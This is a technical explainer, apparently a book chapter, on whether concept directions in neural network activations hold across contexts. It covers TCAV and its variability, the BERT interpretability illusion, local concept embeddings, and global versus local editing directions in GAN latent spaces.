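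This is the same operation as adding the displacement from small dogs to large dogs to the activation for a small car. Uselis and colleagues prove that, if the vectors for different values are independent enough, two combinations per value are enough to train a classifier that labels every other combination correctly. With ten sizes and ten shapes, a classifier trained on 20 combinations would correctly label the other 80.

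They then tried this on networks other groups had trained on large image collections, including CLIP and DINOv2. They estimated the vectors from two combinations per value and tested them on the rest. All the networks recognised the background of rendered animal pictures with more than 90% accuracy. CLIP did best on colours, and DINOv2 on size, shape and orientation. No network was accurate on every property. A more flexible probe worked better when it was trained on activations from more combinations, so using these networks didn't remove the need for varied examples.

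DINOv2's result for size has limited relevance to dogs and cars. One of the data sets contained only hearts, to avoid shapes that look the same when rotated. A size vector that worked there had therefore transferred between hearts in different orientations or positions, not between different shapes. Predicting the correct label is also a lenient test of whether two directions match, because a classifier only has to choose the right value. By the earlier error formula, it can often do so even when two displacements are 60° apart.

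CLIP's training encourages shared readouts. Uselis and colleagues (2026) treat the embedding of a caption such as "a photo of a cat" as a linear probe that has to work for cats of every colour, size and pose. Likewise, a caption that mentions only the colour has to work for many kinds of object. But training encourages this only for combinations that occur in the data. Uselis and colleagues (2025) counted pairs of nouns and adjectives in LAION-400M, a collection of captioned images from the web, and found no examples of most of them. Even ordinary words such as "melted" and "apple" rarely or never occur together. A network trained on such data may process many images of melted cheese without learning whether melting should move an apple's activation in the same direction.

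## Why can a concept vector learned from one set of examples fail on another?

A researcher can learn a "melted" direction from pictures of cheese and apply it to apples without any sign of a problem in the calculation. The best-known method for testing classifiers with such directions is designed to learn one vector for a concept and apply it to every class.

### Concept activation vectors and the TCAV score

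Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors in 2018, together with a test called TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors". To find out whether a classifier uses stripes to recognise zebras, a researcher proceeds as follows:

1. Gather pictures that show stripes, often only about 50, and a set of random pictures.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer.
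3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. Its weights form the concept vector v, which points towards the striped pictures.
4. For each zebra picture, compute the gradient of the network's zebra score with respect to the activation, and take its dot product with v. The result, called the sensitivity, is the rate at which the zebra score changes when the activation moves slightly along v.
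5. Count the zebra pictures with a positive sensitivity. Their share is the TCAV score.
6. Repeat the procedure with other random pictures, average the scores, and compare them with the scores of vectors trained on random pictures alone.

If h(a) is the zebra score for activation a, the sensitivity is

S = ∇h(a)·v.

A TCAV score near 1 means moving along v nearly always favours "zebra", and a score near 0.5 means moving along v has no consistent effect. The score uses only the sign of S, so a network that barely responds to v can get the same score as one that responds strongly.

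The gradient can differ from picture to picture, but v stays the same. Suppose the striped examples are all shirts, and stripes move the activation of a shirt along (1, 0) but the activation of a horse-like animal along (0, 1). Suppose also that the gradient of the zebra score is (−0.1, 1) for every zebra picture. A vector learned from the shirts then gives S = −0.1 for every zebra picture, so the TCAV score is 0. A vector learned from striped animals gives S = 1 and a TCAV score of 1. The first result wrongly suggests that stripes count against "zebra", although they are strong evidence for it.

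A mismatch can also arise within one class, because the classifier's weights are a filter in the earlier sense, but the sensitivity calculation uses them as a displacement of the activations.

### How much of the variation is sampling noise?

Two researchers who use the same striped pictures but different random ones will get different vectors. A TCAV score might be 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, as Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) point out in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*. They proved that, under some technical conditions, the variance of the vector is inversely proportional to the number of random pictures when the concept pictures stay fixed.

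They checked this with N between 10 and 300, computing 50 vectors for each value and repeating the experiment ten times. The variance fell roughly as 1/N in models for images, tables and text, and in models that combine images with text. A difference of means gave the most stable vectors for a given amount of computation.

The variance of the TCAV score fell at first and then often levelled off, even though the vectors kept getting more stable. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this to borderline pictures, whose sensitivity is close to zero. If the limiting sensitivity of a zebra picture is exactly zero, a tiny change in v can flip its sign however large N is. If it is merely small, the sign would settle eventually, but perhaps not by N = 300. Averaging the scores from s independent runs divides the variance by s, so with 2,000 random pictures, 20 runs of 100 give a more stable score than a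 single run of 2,000.

More random pictures don't make a vector more global, however. As N grows, the vector settles on a limit that depends on the concept pictures, and striped shirts can have a different limit from striped animals. Let v_A and v_B be the vectors from two such sets, trained with independent random pictures. Their expected squared distance is approximately

D + c/N,

where D is the squared distance between the two limits and c measures the sampling noise. If the squared distance averages 0.50 at N = 100 and 0.35 at N = 200, then c is 30 and D is 0.20. Sampling noise therefore explains 60% of the squared distance at N = 100, and the remaining 40% would persist with any number of random pictures.

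Even D reflects the choice of pictures as well as the difference between shirts and animals, because 50 other shirts would have given a slightly different limit. To measure that part of the noise, the researcher has to draw new concept pictures within each group, as in the split-half correction. The same check matters for a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, cited by Wenkmann and Garreau, in which vectors for one concept learned from different example sets had low cosine similarity.

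### Layers, correlated concepts and positions

In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) studied three further reasons why a concept vector can mislead. Most of their tests used Elements, a set of computer-generated pictures that each contain several simple shapes. They controlled the colour, texture and position of every shape, so they knew which concepts a class depended on.

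The first reason is that the same concept can have different effects in different layers. Let f be the part of the network between an earlier and a later layer. Vectors v₁ and v₂ from these two layers are consistent if

f(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂

for every activation a. Nicolson and colleagues prove that a differentiable f can satisfy this only if it is a linear map plus a constant, plus possibly a function that repeats itself exactly after each step of v₁. Ordinary network layers don't have this form. A common operation replaces negative numbers with zero, for example. It turns both −2 and −1 into 0 but leaves 3 and 4 unchanged, so adding 1 beforehand has no effect in the first case and adds 1 in the second.

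A displacement that is the same everywhere in one layer therefore usually varies from place to place in the next. The proof covers all of activation space, but real inputs occupy only a small part of it, where f could be nearly linear. In a ResNet-50 classifier, vectors for "striped" from two neighbouring layers were more consistent than random vectors, but not fully consistent. Vectors optimised for consistency were not fully consistent either.

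These differences can change the conclusion of a TCAV test. In ResNet-50, linear classifiers detected stripes with more than 96% accuracy in every layer tested. But a late layer gave high TCAV scores for stripes in the classes "tiger" and "leopard", while scores from earlier layers suggested that stripes had no effect. For 23% of concept and class pairs on Elements and 14% on ImageNet, most layers gave scores on one side of the average for random vectors, but at least a quarter gave scores on the other side.

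The second reason is entanglement, where a vector for one concept also responds to another. Nicolson and colleagues trained networks on three versions of Elements. In the first, colours and shapes were independent, and the vectors for "red" and "triangle" weren't positively related. In the second, only triangles could be red, and the vectors had a small positive cosine. In the third, all triangles were red and nothing else was, and the two vectors were almost as similar as two vectors for the same concept.

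They then tested the class "striped triangle", which doesn't depend on colour. In the second version, "red" still got a high TCAV score. The network correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures with striped triangles, so it evidently doesn't need red to recognise them. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the overlap between the vectors causes the high score. However, the network might still raise its "striped triangle" score slightly for red shapes. Correct labels don't rule out a small effect, and TCAV would count it as much as a large one.

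When concepts exclude each other, the vector for one can also encode the absence of the others. The vector for "red" often pointed partly away from those for "blue" and "green", so it encoded "not blue" and "not green" as well. Such a vector may work less well on pictures where an object can be both red and blue.

The third reason is the concept's position in the example images. When the striped examples had stripes only on the left, the resulting vector had most of its length in the parts of the activation that correspond to the left of the picture, so it represented stripes on the left rather than stripes everywhere. Nicolson and colleagues used this effect to test a network trained to recognise "striped triangles on the left". The vector for stripes on the left got a high TCAV score, while the one for stripes on the right often did no better than random vectors.

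These problems can be hard to notice. For example, Nicolson and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to detect melanoma and learned vectors for medical concepts such as "irregular streaks", using 70 pictures per concept. With random pictures as the negative examples, the linear classifiers reached only 50 to 65% accuracy. With pictures labelled as lacking the feature, they reached 60 to 75%, but vectors with opposite meanings became unexpectedly similar. The vector for regular blood vessels had a cosine of 0.11 with the one for irregular blood vessels, and zero or negative cosines with all the others. This is probably because the two concepts shared their negative examples, so both vectors partly encoded "has visible vessels".

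Many of the TCAV scores nevertheless agreed across layers and matched medical expectations; the irregular features, for instance, favoured "malignant". But Nicolson and colleagues decided that the scores weren't interpretable, because the vectors probably didn't represent the concepts they were named after. Agreement between layers rules out one kind of error, but a flaw in the examples can affect the vectors in every layer.

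### A separate vector for each picture

If pictures of one concept differ enough, a single vector may average over several distinct groups. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade, 2023) fitted a separate vector to each picture to find such groups. Fitting vectors to random subsets wouldn't have worked, because a random subset is unlikely to consist mostly of one rare type. For example, if ten of 100 car pictures show a rare type, a random sample of ten has less than one chance in a million of including seven or more of them.

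The method needs pictures in which someone has outlined the object, such as a car. At each position in the picture, a network layer outputs one number per channel. The concept vector assigns a weight to each channel, and the weighted sums form a coarse map of where the network might be detecting a car. The researchers enlarge this map to 100 by 100 points, squeeze its values into the range from 0 to 1, and compare it with the outline. An optimiser starts with all weights at zero and adjusts them for 50 rounds to make the map high inside the outline and low outside it. If the car covers 5% of the picture, a point on the car counts 19 times as much as a point in the background, because otherwise a map that was low everywhere would score well.

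Net2Vec, an earlier method, solves the same problem for all pictures at once and produces a single vector. Mikriukov and colleagues compared the two approaches on six networks: a Vision Transformer, three other classifiers or transformers, and two object detectors. They used 2,382 pictures of everyday scenes from the MS COCO collection, with 3,212 outlined regions in 19 categories.

In both object detectors, the vectors for cars formed three groups, for nearby, middle-distance and distant cars. In the four classifiers, only the nearby and middle-distance groups appeared. The vector that picks out a car therefore seems to depend on how large the car looks. But the researchers chose the cut-off between groups by hand, so the number three has little significance.

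The vectors for different concepts also overlapped. The researchers grouped the vectors from all the categories and measured purity, the share of vectors that belong to the most common concept in their group. On MS COCO, purity ranged from 0.22 in the last layer of one detector to 0.61 in the last layer of Swin, an image transformer. More than a fifth of a given vector's nearest neighbours belonged to another concept. Cars, trucks and buses were often confused, partly because of labelling errors and partly because "truck" covers everything from vans to articulated lorries. The procedure produced an average of 17 to 21 groups in every network, but it kept splitting mixed groups until they held less than 5% of the vectors, so these counts are weak evidence of how many natural groups exist.

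These vectors can differ for reasons other than differences between the cars. Each vector is a filter that separates one car from one background, so it can change when only the background changes. The vectors also contain noise. When Mikriukov and colleagues added random noise to the pictures, with a standard deviation of 3% of the brightness range, the average correlation between a picture's old and new vectors was between 0.67 and 0.98, depending on the layer. Such noise alone wouldn't sort cars by distance, but a distant car covers few positions in the layer, so its vector is probably among the least certain.

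To compare their vectors with single-vector methods, the researchers measured how well each vector reproduced the outlines. They divided the area shared by the predicted and true regions by the total area the two cover, so a perfect match scores 1. In five of the six networks, vectors for single pictures averaged between 0.55 and 0.77, depending on the layer. In Swin's first layer tested, the fit failed for 97% of the pictures. The researchers scored these vectors on the same pictures they had fitted them to, so the scores set an upper limit and don't measure how well the vectors transfer to other pictures.

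To transfer the vectors to other pictures, Mikriukov and colleagues averaged them within each group. The average from the group that best matched a picture did about as well as Net2Vec or slightly better. The average of all the vectors for a concept did worse than Net2Vec, and about as well as a version of Net2Vec limited to 16 channels.

The result weakens the case against single vectors. Cars at different distances had different local vectors, yet one vector trained on all of them found cars about as well as the group averages, even though those allowed a choice between several groups. As in the earlier example with K classes, a common readout can exist even if the best direction differs between regions. The single vector had to be trained on all the pictures together, because averaging the local vectors gave a worse one. An average score could also hide the single vector's failure on a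 rare group, such as very distant cars.

### The BERT illusion

A direction in a language model can appear to represent one concept in one collection of texts and a different concept in another. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) reported this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, a study of a language model from 2018. They represented each sentence by the 768 numbers that BERT's last layer computes for it. Their 624,712 sentences came from four sources: 164,246 questions from the website Quora, 58,645 sentences from a question-answering data set based on Wikipedia, 203,736 from Wikipedia itself, and 198,085 from online novels.

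People often interpret a neuron by looking at the inputs that activate it most. For neuron 221, the top Quora sentences were questions about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering data, the top sentences began with a date and were about historical events. In the novels, they were about people taking objects out of pockets or briefcases. Someone who saw only one of these sets could confidently label the neuron, but the label would be wrong for the other two.

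To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators sets of ten sentences taken from the top of a neuron's range, from the top of a random direction's range, or at random. Annotators knew the corpus but not whether the sentences were top sentences or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons (80%) and 27 of 33 random directions (82%), compared with 4 of 29 random draws (14%). Neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora.

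Random directions, which nobody trained to represent anything, looked as meaningful as the neurons did. A clear pattern among the top sentences is therefore very weak evidence that a neuron or direction encodes a concept.

Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. The corpora occupy different regions of activation space, and a linear classifier could distinguish most of them with high accuracy. Within each region, similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction tend to be neighbours that share a topic. Annotators also see patterns too readily. The number they reported per direction varied by annotator, from about 0.6 to 1.6.

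The second cause received some direct support. The distances among a direction's top sentences were closer to those sentences' nearest-neighbour distances when the direction seemed meaningful than when it seemed meaningless. A few unusual sentences also kept appearing in the top ten. In the Quora data, the most isolated 1% of sentences filled 48% of all top-ten places. But the illusion persisted after the researchers removed the most isolated 1% or even 10%, so outliers alone don't explain it.

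Bolukbasi and colleagues then distinguish three ways in which a model could represent a concept:

- A global concept has a direction along which it becomes more common from any starting point.
- A dataset-level concept has a direction that works only in the region a particular data set occupies.
- A local concept forms a cluster but has no direction. Sentences about mathematics may lie close together without becoming more frequent along any line.

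The middle category corresponds to a local direction in the terms used for dogs and cars, whereas a "local concept" has no direction.

To see which kinds occur, the researchers used a word's frequency as a stand-in for a concept. They took 915 words that appeared at least 100 times in every corpus. For each neuron, they sorted a corpus's sentences into five equal groups by activation and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from the lowest group to the highest.

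| Corpora with a steady rise or fall | Share of neuron–word pairs |
|---|---|
| Any one corpus | 22.7 to 29.6% |
| Any two corpora | 7.4 to 10.9% |
| Any three corpora | 3.0 to 4.2% |
| All four | 1.9% |

Five groups can appear in 120 different orders, and two of these are steady, so 2/120, or 1.7%, of pairs would show a steady trend in one corpus by chance. The 1.9% figure has a much lower baseline because it requires a steady trend in all four corpora. If the orders were random and independent, that would occur about once in 13 million pairs.

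That baseline is too generous, because words differ in frequency between topics, and a smooth trend is more likely than a random order to be steady. A stricter baseline assumes only that the corpora are unrelated, so the expected share is the product of the rates in the four single corpora, or 0.5%. The observed share is nearly four times that. Some directions in BERT do seem to work across very different texts. But of the pairs with a steady trend in one corpus, only 6 to 8% had one in all four, and in a few of those the word became more frequent in some corpora and less frequent in others.

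Global directions may be more common than this suggests, since the test examined only the 768 axes and a concept's direction could lie between them. But the words with steady trends along the most neurons were mainly quotation marks and ordinary words such as "can", "is" and "was", which may reflect grammar or style more than subject matter. The study also covers only text and a single model, which is much older and smaller than current ones. Steering experiments give more direct evidence of how much directions in newer language models depend on context.

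### Remedies and their costs

The easiest precaution is to vary the examples. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several data sets, and Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing vectors in several layers and checking how similar they are to vectors for related concepts. These checks can show that a direction holds only in one region, but they don't produce one that works elsewhere.

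In 2022, Crabbé and van der Schaar proposed a more flexible alternative, the concept activation region. It replaces the linear classifier with a kernel support vector machine, which classifies a new activation by its similarity to labelled examples. The boundary between "striped" and "not striped" can then curve, and the striped region can consist of separate pieces for shirts and for zebras. But if the only striped examples are shirts, the region may not include zebras.

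Computing a region also becomes slow when there are many random examples. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the time needed grows with the square of their number, so ten times as many examples take about 100 times as long. For a vector, the time grows only in proportion to the number of examples. A region also provides no single vector to add to an activation, because the direction that leads into it differs from point to point. Mikriukov and colleagues object that the method still assumes a sharp boundary, which doesn't exist where the pictures of two concepts, such as "car" and "truck", overlap.

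Deep Feature Interpolation (Upchurch et al., 2017) still uses simple vector arithmetic, but it computes a separate attribute vector for each image from that image's nearest neighbours. To make a face look older, for instance, one would compare old and young faces that resemble it, rather than average over all faces. If the direction for age changes gradually from one region to another, a vector from nearby faces should be closer to the correct direction.

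Vectors computed from smaller neighbourhoods are noisier, because fewer examples contribute to each one. On a manifold with intrinsic dimension d, halving the radius of the neighbourhood leaves about 1 in 2^d of the examples. With d = 10, that is about 1 in 1,000, so a neighbourhood of 100,000 labelled faces would shrink to about 100. A researcher therefore has to balance the risk that the direction changes across a wide neighbourhood against the risk that noise hides it in a narrow one.

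The method also needs examples near the image both with and without the concept. A photograph of a car has rusty and clean cars near it, but a photograph of a dog has no rusty neighbours, so any "rusty" vector for it has to come from another part of the manifold.

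## Do editing directions in image generators work from every starting image?

Image generators let researchers test a direction even when suitable photographs are scarce. A generator turns an internal code into a picture, so a researcher can add a direction to the code and check whether only the intended property changed in the new picture. The researcher can then repeat the edit on thousands of other pictures with little extra work.

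A generative adversarial network, or GAN, contains a generator that learns to produce pictures which a second network can't tell from real photographs. The generator computes a picture G(z) from a latent code z, typically a list of 512 random numbers. Let T be the ideal edit, such as making a face older and changing nothing else. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the Latent Space of GAN through Local Dimension Estimation*, treat a direction v as global if

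G(z + v) = T(G(z)) for every code z.

Most of the studies below use StyleGAN or its successor StyleGAN2. In these models, an eight-layer mapping network f turns a list of 512 numbers, z, into another list of 512 numbers, w, and a synthesis network then produces the picture from w. The codes z come from a normal distribution that covers all of their space, Z, but the codes w fill only the region that the mapping network can reach, which researchers call W. This region is a data manifold of generated rather than real examples, and an edit can move a code off it.

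### One direction for every face

Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, looked for global directions for pose, smile, age, gender and eyeglasses. They generated 500,000 faces with PGGAN, a GAN without a mapping network, and scored each face with a separate attribute classifier. According to the extended version, *InterFaceGAN* (2020), for each attribute they took the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces and trained a linear classifier on 70% of these faces' codes. The classifier's weights, scaled to length 1, gave the direction n.

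These classifiers were 96 to 100% accurate on the clear cases left out of training. On the other 480,000 faces, accuracy ranged from 75% for age to 90% for pose. These lower figures may understate how well the directions track the properties, because the labels for ambiguous faces are unreliable.

A classifier's weights w are a filter, which generally differs from the displacement needed for editing. That displacement is the pattern a = Σw, where Σ is the covariance matrix. In Z, the filter and the pattern are the same because the numbers in z are independent and have variance 1, which makes Σ the identity. In W, Σ is not the identity, so the two generally differ.

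Editing an image means replacing its code z with z + αn. Shen and colleagues found that this worked for all five properties when the code stayed near the classifier's boundary. Moving along the pose direction rotated heads gradually, although the classifier had learned only to separate left from right. It also produced profile views, which were scarce in the training photographs.

Once a code was more than about five units from the boundary, the picture no longer looked like the same person. Since n has length 1, n·z follows a standard normal distribution, so fewer than one in a million random codes lie that far out. How far a code can safely move therefore depends on the starting image. A code on the boundary can move four units and stay within that range, but the same step takes a code that starts at 3 to 7. As α grows, αn also outweighs the original code, and every face moves towards the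 same extreme one.

Some side effects appear even with small steps. Making a face older, for instance, tended to add glasses. If n₁ is the age direction and n₂ the glasses direction, a step α along n₁ raises the projection onto n₂ by

α·(n₁·n₂).

*InterFaceGAN* reports that age and glasses were correlated in the generated faces about as strongly as in the training photographs, so making a face older can also add glasses. The remedy is to edit along n₁ − (n₁·n₂)n₂, where n₁ and n₂ are unit vectors for age and glasses. This new direction is at right angles to the glasses direction. The side effect would occur in a flat space too, so it isn't evidence that the age direction changes from one region to another.

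In StyleGAN, pose edits in Z also changed the person's skin colour when they were long, but not when they were short. Long edits in W were more robust. This would be expected if the pose direction changes across Z, but the side effect could also grow steadily and be too small to notice in short edits.

Two later methods find global directions without labels. GANSpace, by Härkönen and colleagues, applies PCA to many codes and lets people inspect what each component changes. SeFa, by Shen and Zhou, takes its directions from the first weight matrix that the generator applies to the code. GANSpace directions worked on many pictures but failed on some. For example, a direction that moved the light in cat pictures also darkened the cats' stripes.

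### Directions computed at a single point

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Do Not Escape From the Manifold*, compute a new set of directions at every code. Their method, Local Basis, starts from the Jacobian J of the mapping network at z. This is a 512 × 512 matrix in which each entry gives the rate at which one number of w changes as one number of z increases. For a small change δ,

f(z + δ) ≈ f(z) + Jδ.

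A singular value decomposition then finds pairs of unit vectors u_i and v_i such that

J·u_i = σ_i·v_i, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …

Moving z a small distance ε along u₁ moves w about εσ₁ along v₁, farther than any other change of the same size would. The vector u₂ has the largest effect among the directions perpendicular to u₁, and so on. The vectors v₁, v₂, … are the Local Basis at w. They are tangent to W and, to a linear approximation, equal the principal components of the codes produced by adding slight noise to z. Computing them took about 0.05 seconds on an ordinary graphics card.

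The circle from earlier gives a small example if z has two numbers, a and b, and f(a, b) = (cos a, sin a, b/10). At a = 0, the first direction is (0, 1, 0) with σ₁ = 1, and the second is (0, 0, 1) with σ₂ = 0.1. At a = 90°, the first has turned to (−1, 0, 0) while the second is unchanged, so the basis contains one local direction and one global one.

In StyleGAN2's W space, the singular values fall quickly, and the 150th is about 0.5% of the first. In their study of local dimension, Choi and colleagues used this drop to estimate how many of the 512 directions matter at a given code. They estimated 44 for one face, though the number depends on a cut-off they chose by hand.

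They also checked how far W extends along each local direction. They moved w a distance of 2 along one direction, then searched for a z whose f(z) came as close as possible to the new point. The remaining gap grew steadily from the first directions to the last, so even a tangent direction can lead off the manifold quickly if the manifold is narrow in that direction.

### Long edits along a curve

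A straight line along a tangent direction leaves a curved manifold sooner or later. Choi and colleagues avoid this by dividing a long edit into short pieces:

1. Choose a total length L, a number of steps N, and a starting direction v_k with its partner u_k.
2. Move z by L/(N·σ_k) along u_k and compute the new w = f(z). The division by σ_k makes w move about L/N.
3. Compute the Local Basis at the new point. Continue along the vector most nearly parallel to the last one, with its sign reversed if it points backwards.
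4. Repeat until all N steps are done.

Every w on the path is an output of the mapping network, so the path stays in W. In the circle example, a curved edit of length 1.57 ends at 90°, while the straight edit of the same length reaches only 57.5° and leaves the circle.

The researchers compared the methods on StyleGAN2 trained on photographs of faces, with edits up to length 12 in W. They scored 10,000 edited pictures at each length with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of an image classifier's activations on two sets of pictures. A low FID means the edited pictures resemble real ones. For short edits, GANSpace and SeFa also had low scores, but their scores rose sharply as the edits got longer, and the faces became badly distorted. Local Basis kept much lower scores, and the curved version was even more stable.

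FID measures realism, though, and a direction that changes the wrong property can still produce realistic faces. The first vector of the Local Basis might also change pose in one face and hair in another. The result is good evidence that local directions keep edits on the manifold, but weak evidence that they change the same property from face to face.

In an experiment with age, following the local geometry kept faces realistic, but a global direction was still needed to age them reliably. The researchers took an "old" direction from StyleCLIP, which derives editing directions from text, and made edits with a total length of 4. Following this direction in a straight line added only wrinkles before the face collapsed. When they followed a curved path and at every step picked the local vector most similar to the "old" direction, the faces aged convincingly and in varied ways. When they used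 the "old" direction only at the first step, the pictures stayed realistic but didn't reliably get older.

### How much do the local directions differ?

To compare two places in W, Choi and colleagues take the subspace spanned by the first k local directions at each. Two such subspaces have k principal angles between them. The smallest is the angle between the two closest lines, one from each subspace. The next is the smallest angle among lines at right angles to those already used, and so on. The geodesic metric combines all of them:

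d = √(θ₁² + θ₂² + … + θ_k²).

They also used the projection metric, which depends only on the largest angle. They calculated both metrics for 1,000 pairs of random codes and 1,000 pairs of close codes, in which the two values of z were 0.1 apart. Random values of z are typically about 32 apart.

The local subspaces at random codes differed from each other far more than those at nearby codes did, but less than random subspaces of the whole 512-dimensional space. The researchers conclude that W is warped but its local subspaces are partly aligned. The GANSpace subspace was closer to a typical local subspace than two local subspaces at random codes were to each other, so it captures some of what the local subspaces share.

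The projection metric is a poor guide to how much they share. In their later study of local dimension, Choi and colleagues compared pairs of 50-dimensional subspaces. If two subspaces have 49 dimensions in common and the last is at right angles, the projection metric is 1, the same as if they had nothing in common. The geodesic metric is 1.57 in the first case and 11.1 in the second. They therefore used the geodesic metric, adjusted for the number of dimensions, to define a score called Distortion:

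Distortion = average distance between random codes / average distance between close codes.

Across the layers of the mapping network, Distortion correlated with the FID gap, the difference in realism between GANSpace edits and Local Basis edits. The correlation was 0.98 for a generator of cats, and 0.81 and 0.70 for two generators of faces. Each correlation uses at most eight layers of one network, so the exact values mean little, but in all three generators, global edits tended to damage pictures more in layers whose local subspaces varied more.

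The layer therefore matters. Layer 7 and layer 8, whose output is W, had the lowest Distortion, and layer 3 had the highest in the face generator used to compare edits. In layer 7, a GANSpace direction opened a person's mouth without changing the rest of the face. In W, the same edit also lengthened the nose, and a direction for brightening the face added lipstick.

A low Distortion doesn't guarantee that directions are global, because two regions can share a subspace while the edit directions within it differ. Suppose smiling moves a code along the x axis and ageing moves it along the y axis in one region, but the axes are swapped in another. Both regions have the same plane, so the distance between the two subspaces is zero, but the smile direction from one region makes people look older in the other.

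### Averaging the local directions

*Finding the Global Semantic Representation in GAN through Fréchet Mean* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) combines local directions into a global set. A plain average doesn't work, because the singular value decomposition leaves each direction's sign arbitrary and the order of the directions can change between codes. Averaging v with −v gives zero.

The Fréchet mean avoids this by defining the average of several points as the point with the smallest total squared distance to them. This matches the usual average for ordinary points, and it also works for anything else that has distances, including subspaces. The researchers compute the local subspaces at 1,000 codes and search for the subspace with the smallest total squared geodesic distance to all of them. They then project the local directions onto this subspace and use the same principle to find an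 average orientation for its axes, which form the Fréchet basis.

They compared their method with GANSpace and SeFa in the W space of a StyleGAN2 trained on faces. Besides FID, they measured DCI, a score of up to 1 for how well each property lines up with a single axis. To compute DCI, they used classifiers to label 10,000 generated faces for 40 attributes. They also used the second step of their method to replace the axes within the GANSpace and SeFa subspaces, keeping the subspaces themselves unchanged.

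| Directions | FID (lower is better) | DCI (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Fréchet basis | 7.49 | 0.350 |
| GANSpace | 8.90 | 0.312 |
| GANSpace with new axes | 8.63 | 0.336 |
| SeFa | 11.79 | 0.307 |
| SeFa with new axes | 7.89 | 0.337 |

Choosing new axes within SeFa's subspace removed most of its disadvantage, so the subspace was better than SeFa's original directions suggested. However, the FID values come from edits along one direction per method, and a DCI of 0.35 means the axes are still far from matching one property each. In six layers of each of three face generators, the Fréchet basis had a higher DCI than GANSpace in every layer but one.

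The Fréchet basis also did better than Local Basis within small neighbourhoods, where local directions should have the advantage. The researchers made 1,000 variations around each of 100 codes and computed DCI separately for each neighbourhood. The Fréchet basis averaged 0.740 against 0.665 for Local Basis in StyleGAN2, 0.726 against 0.704 in a StyleGAN2 variant, and 0.733 against 0.677 in the original StyleGAN.

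Unstable singular vectors may explain this. If the two largest singular values are 1.01 and 1.00, a tiny change in the Jacobian can swap the first two directions or mix them, although the plane they span hardly moves. Local Basis ranks directions by how far they move the code, which needn't match how people divide a picture into properties. Averaging over many codes may cancel some of this mixing.

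Individual edits had mixed results. The researchers started from GANSpace directions that people had already labelled, and chose the most nearly parallel direction from each of the other methods:

- **Baldness in faces.** GANSpace damaged the pictures more than the other two methods did.
- **Clouds over churches.** With Local Basis, some edits never produced clouds, and another had clouds at every setting. The two global methods changed the clouds as intended.
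- **Turning a car from side to front.** Local Basis had no visible effect.
- **White horses.** The Fréchet basis affected some pictures more than GANSpace and Local Basis did.

The matching procedure may cause some of Local Basis's failures. If "clouds" corresponds to a mixture of three local vectors at some code, choosing the single closest vector gives the wrong edit, even though the local subspace contains the right one. The failures are therefore evidence against treating individual local vectors as properties, but the cloud direction could still vary between pictures.

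Newer tools still use local directions. *LatentGandr* (2026), a system for visually exploring a generator's codes, uses PCA on local neighbourhoods, whereas an earlier tool, GANSlider, uses one PCA for the whole space. Part of its evaluation compares how accurately the two reconstruct codes. With the same number of components, a global PCA can't fit a neighbourhood better than a PCA of that neighbourhood alone, because PCA finds the flat subspace that best fits its data. The comparison therefore measures how much better the local fit is, but it doesn't test whether edits along the components change the same property everywhere.

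### Generators that looked almost flat

An earlier study seems to contradict the finding that W is warped. Shao, Kumar and Fletcher (2017), in *The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models*, measured the manifold of pictures that a variational autoencoder can generate. They trained one autoencoder on about 160,000 photographs of celebrities and another on photographs of house numbers. Both used codes of 32 numbers.

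To find a geodesic between two pictures, they began with a straight line of codes z₀, z₁, …, z_T. They kept the ends fixed and moved the codes in between to minimize

‖g(z₁) − g(z₀)‖² + … + ‖g(z_T) − g(z_{T−1})‖²,

where g(z) is the picture that the decoder generates from z. The result works like a chain of rubber bands stretched along the manifold. On a saddle-shaped test surface, the geodesic was about 35% shorter than the path from the straight line of codes. For faces and house numbers, the difference was much smaller.

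The researchers also measured how well distances grouped pictures with the same attributes, on a scale where 1 is best. Geodesic distances scored 0.778 for faces and 0.9025 for house numbers, compared with 0.764 and 0.9021 for straight distances between codes. Distances from a curved space produce negative eigenvalues when fitted into a flat space, and these did appear, but they were tiny.

Finally, they edited hair colour and opened mouths using two methods. One added the difference between two average codes to a new face's code. The other carried the change along a geodesic, rotating it only as much as needed to keep it tangent to the manifold, and then applied it to the new face. The results looked almost the same, which supports a shared direction. But the mouth test started from faces with the same hair colour and closed mouth as the group that supplied the direction, so it didn't test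 whether a direction from one region works in a very different one.

Shao and colleagues point out that a flat manifold needn't be straight. A rolled-up sheet of paper has zero curvature in their sense, because rolling doesn't change any distance along the paper. But after a quarter of a turn, one tangent direction has rotated by 90°, so the distance between the two tangent planes is 1.57 in the geodesic metric for subspaces. The sheet would therefore count as flat in the 2017 study but warped in the Local Basis study.

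The two studies also differ in that Shao and colleagues measured pictures in pixel space, while Choi and colleagues measured the codes in W, before the synthesis network turned them into pictures. In the autoencoder, every list of 32 numbers is a valid code, so an edit can't leave the generated manifold, although it can reach codes that rarely occurred in training. In StyleGAN2, an edit can produce a w that the mapping network never would. Shao and colleagues caution that they tried only one kind of network on two collections of pictures.

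### Directions that change the picture most

How the synthesis network responds to directions in W is a separate question from whether W is warped. In *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications*, Wang and Ponce (2021) ranked the directions at each code by how quickly the generated image changed along them, measuring change with a distance that approximates human judgements of similarity.

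A few directions changed the image far more than the rest. In BigGAN, which generates many kinds of object, these directions changed which way a head faced, its size or how close it appeared. Directions with smaller effects changed the background or the shading, and many had hardly any visible effect.

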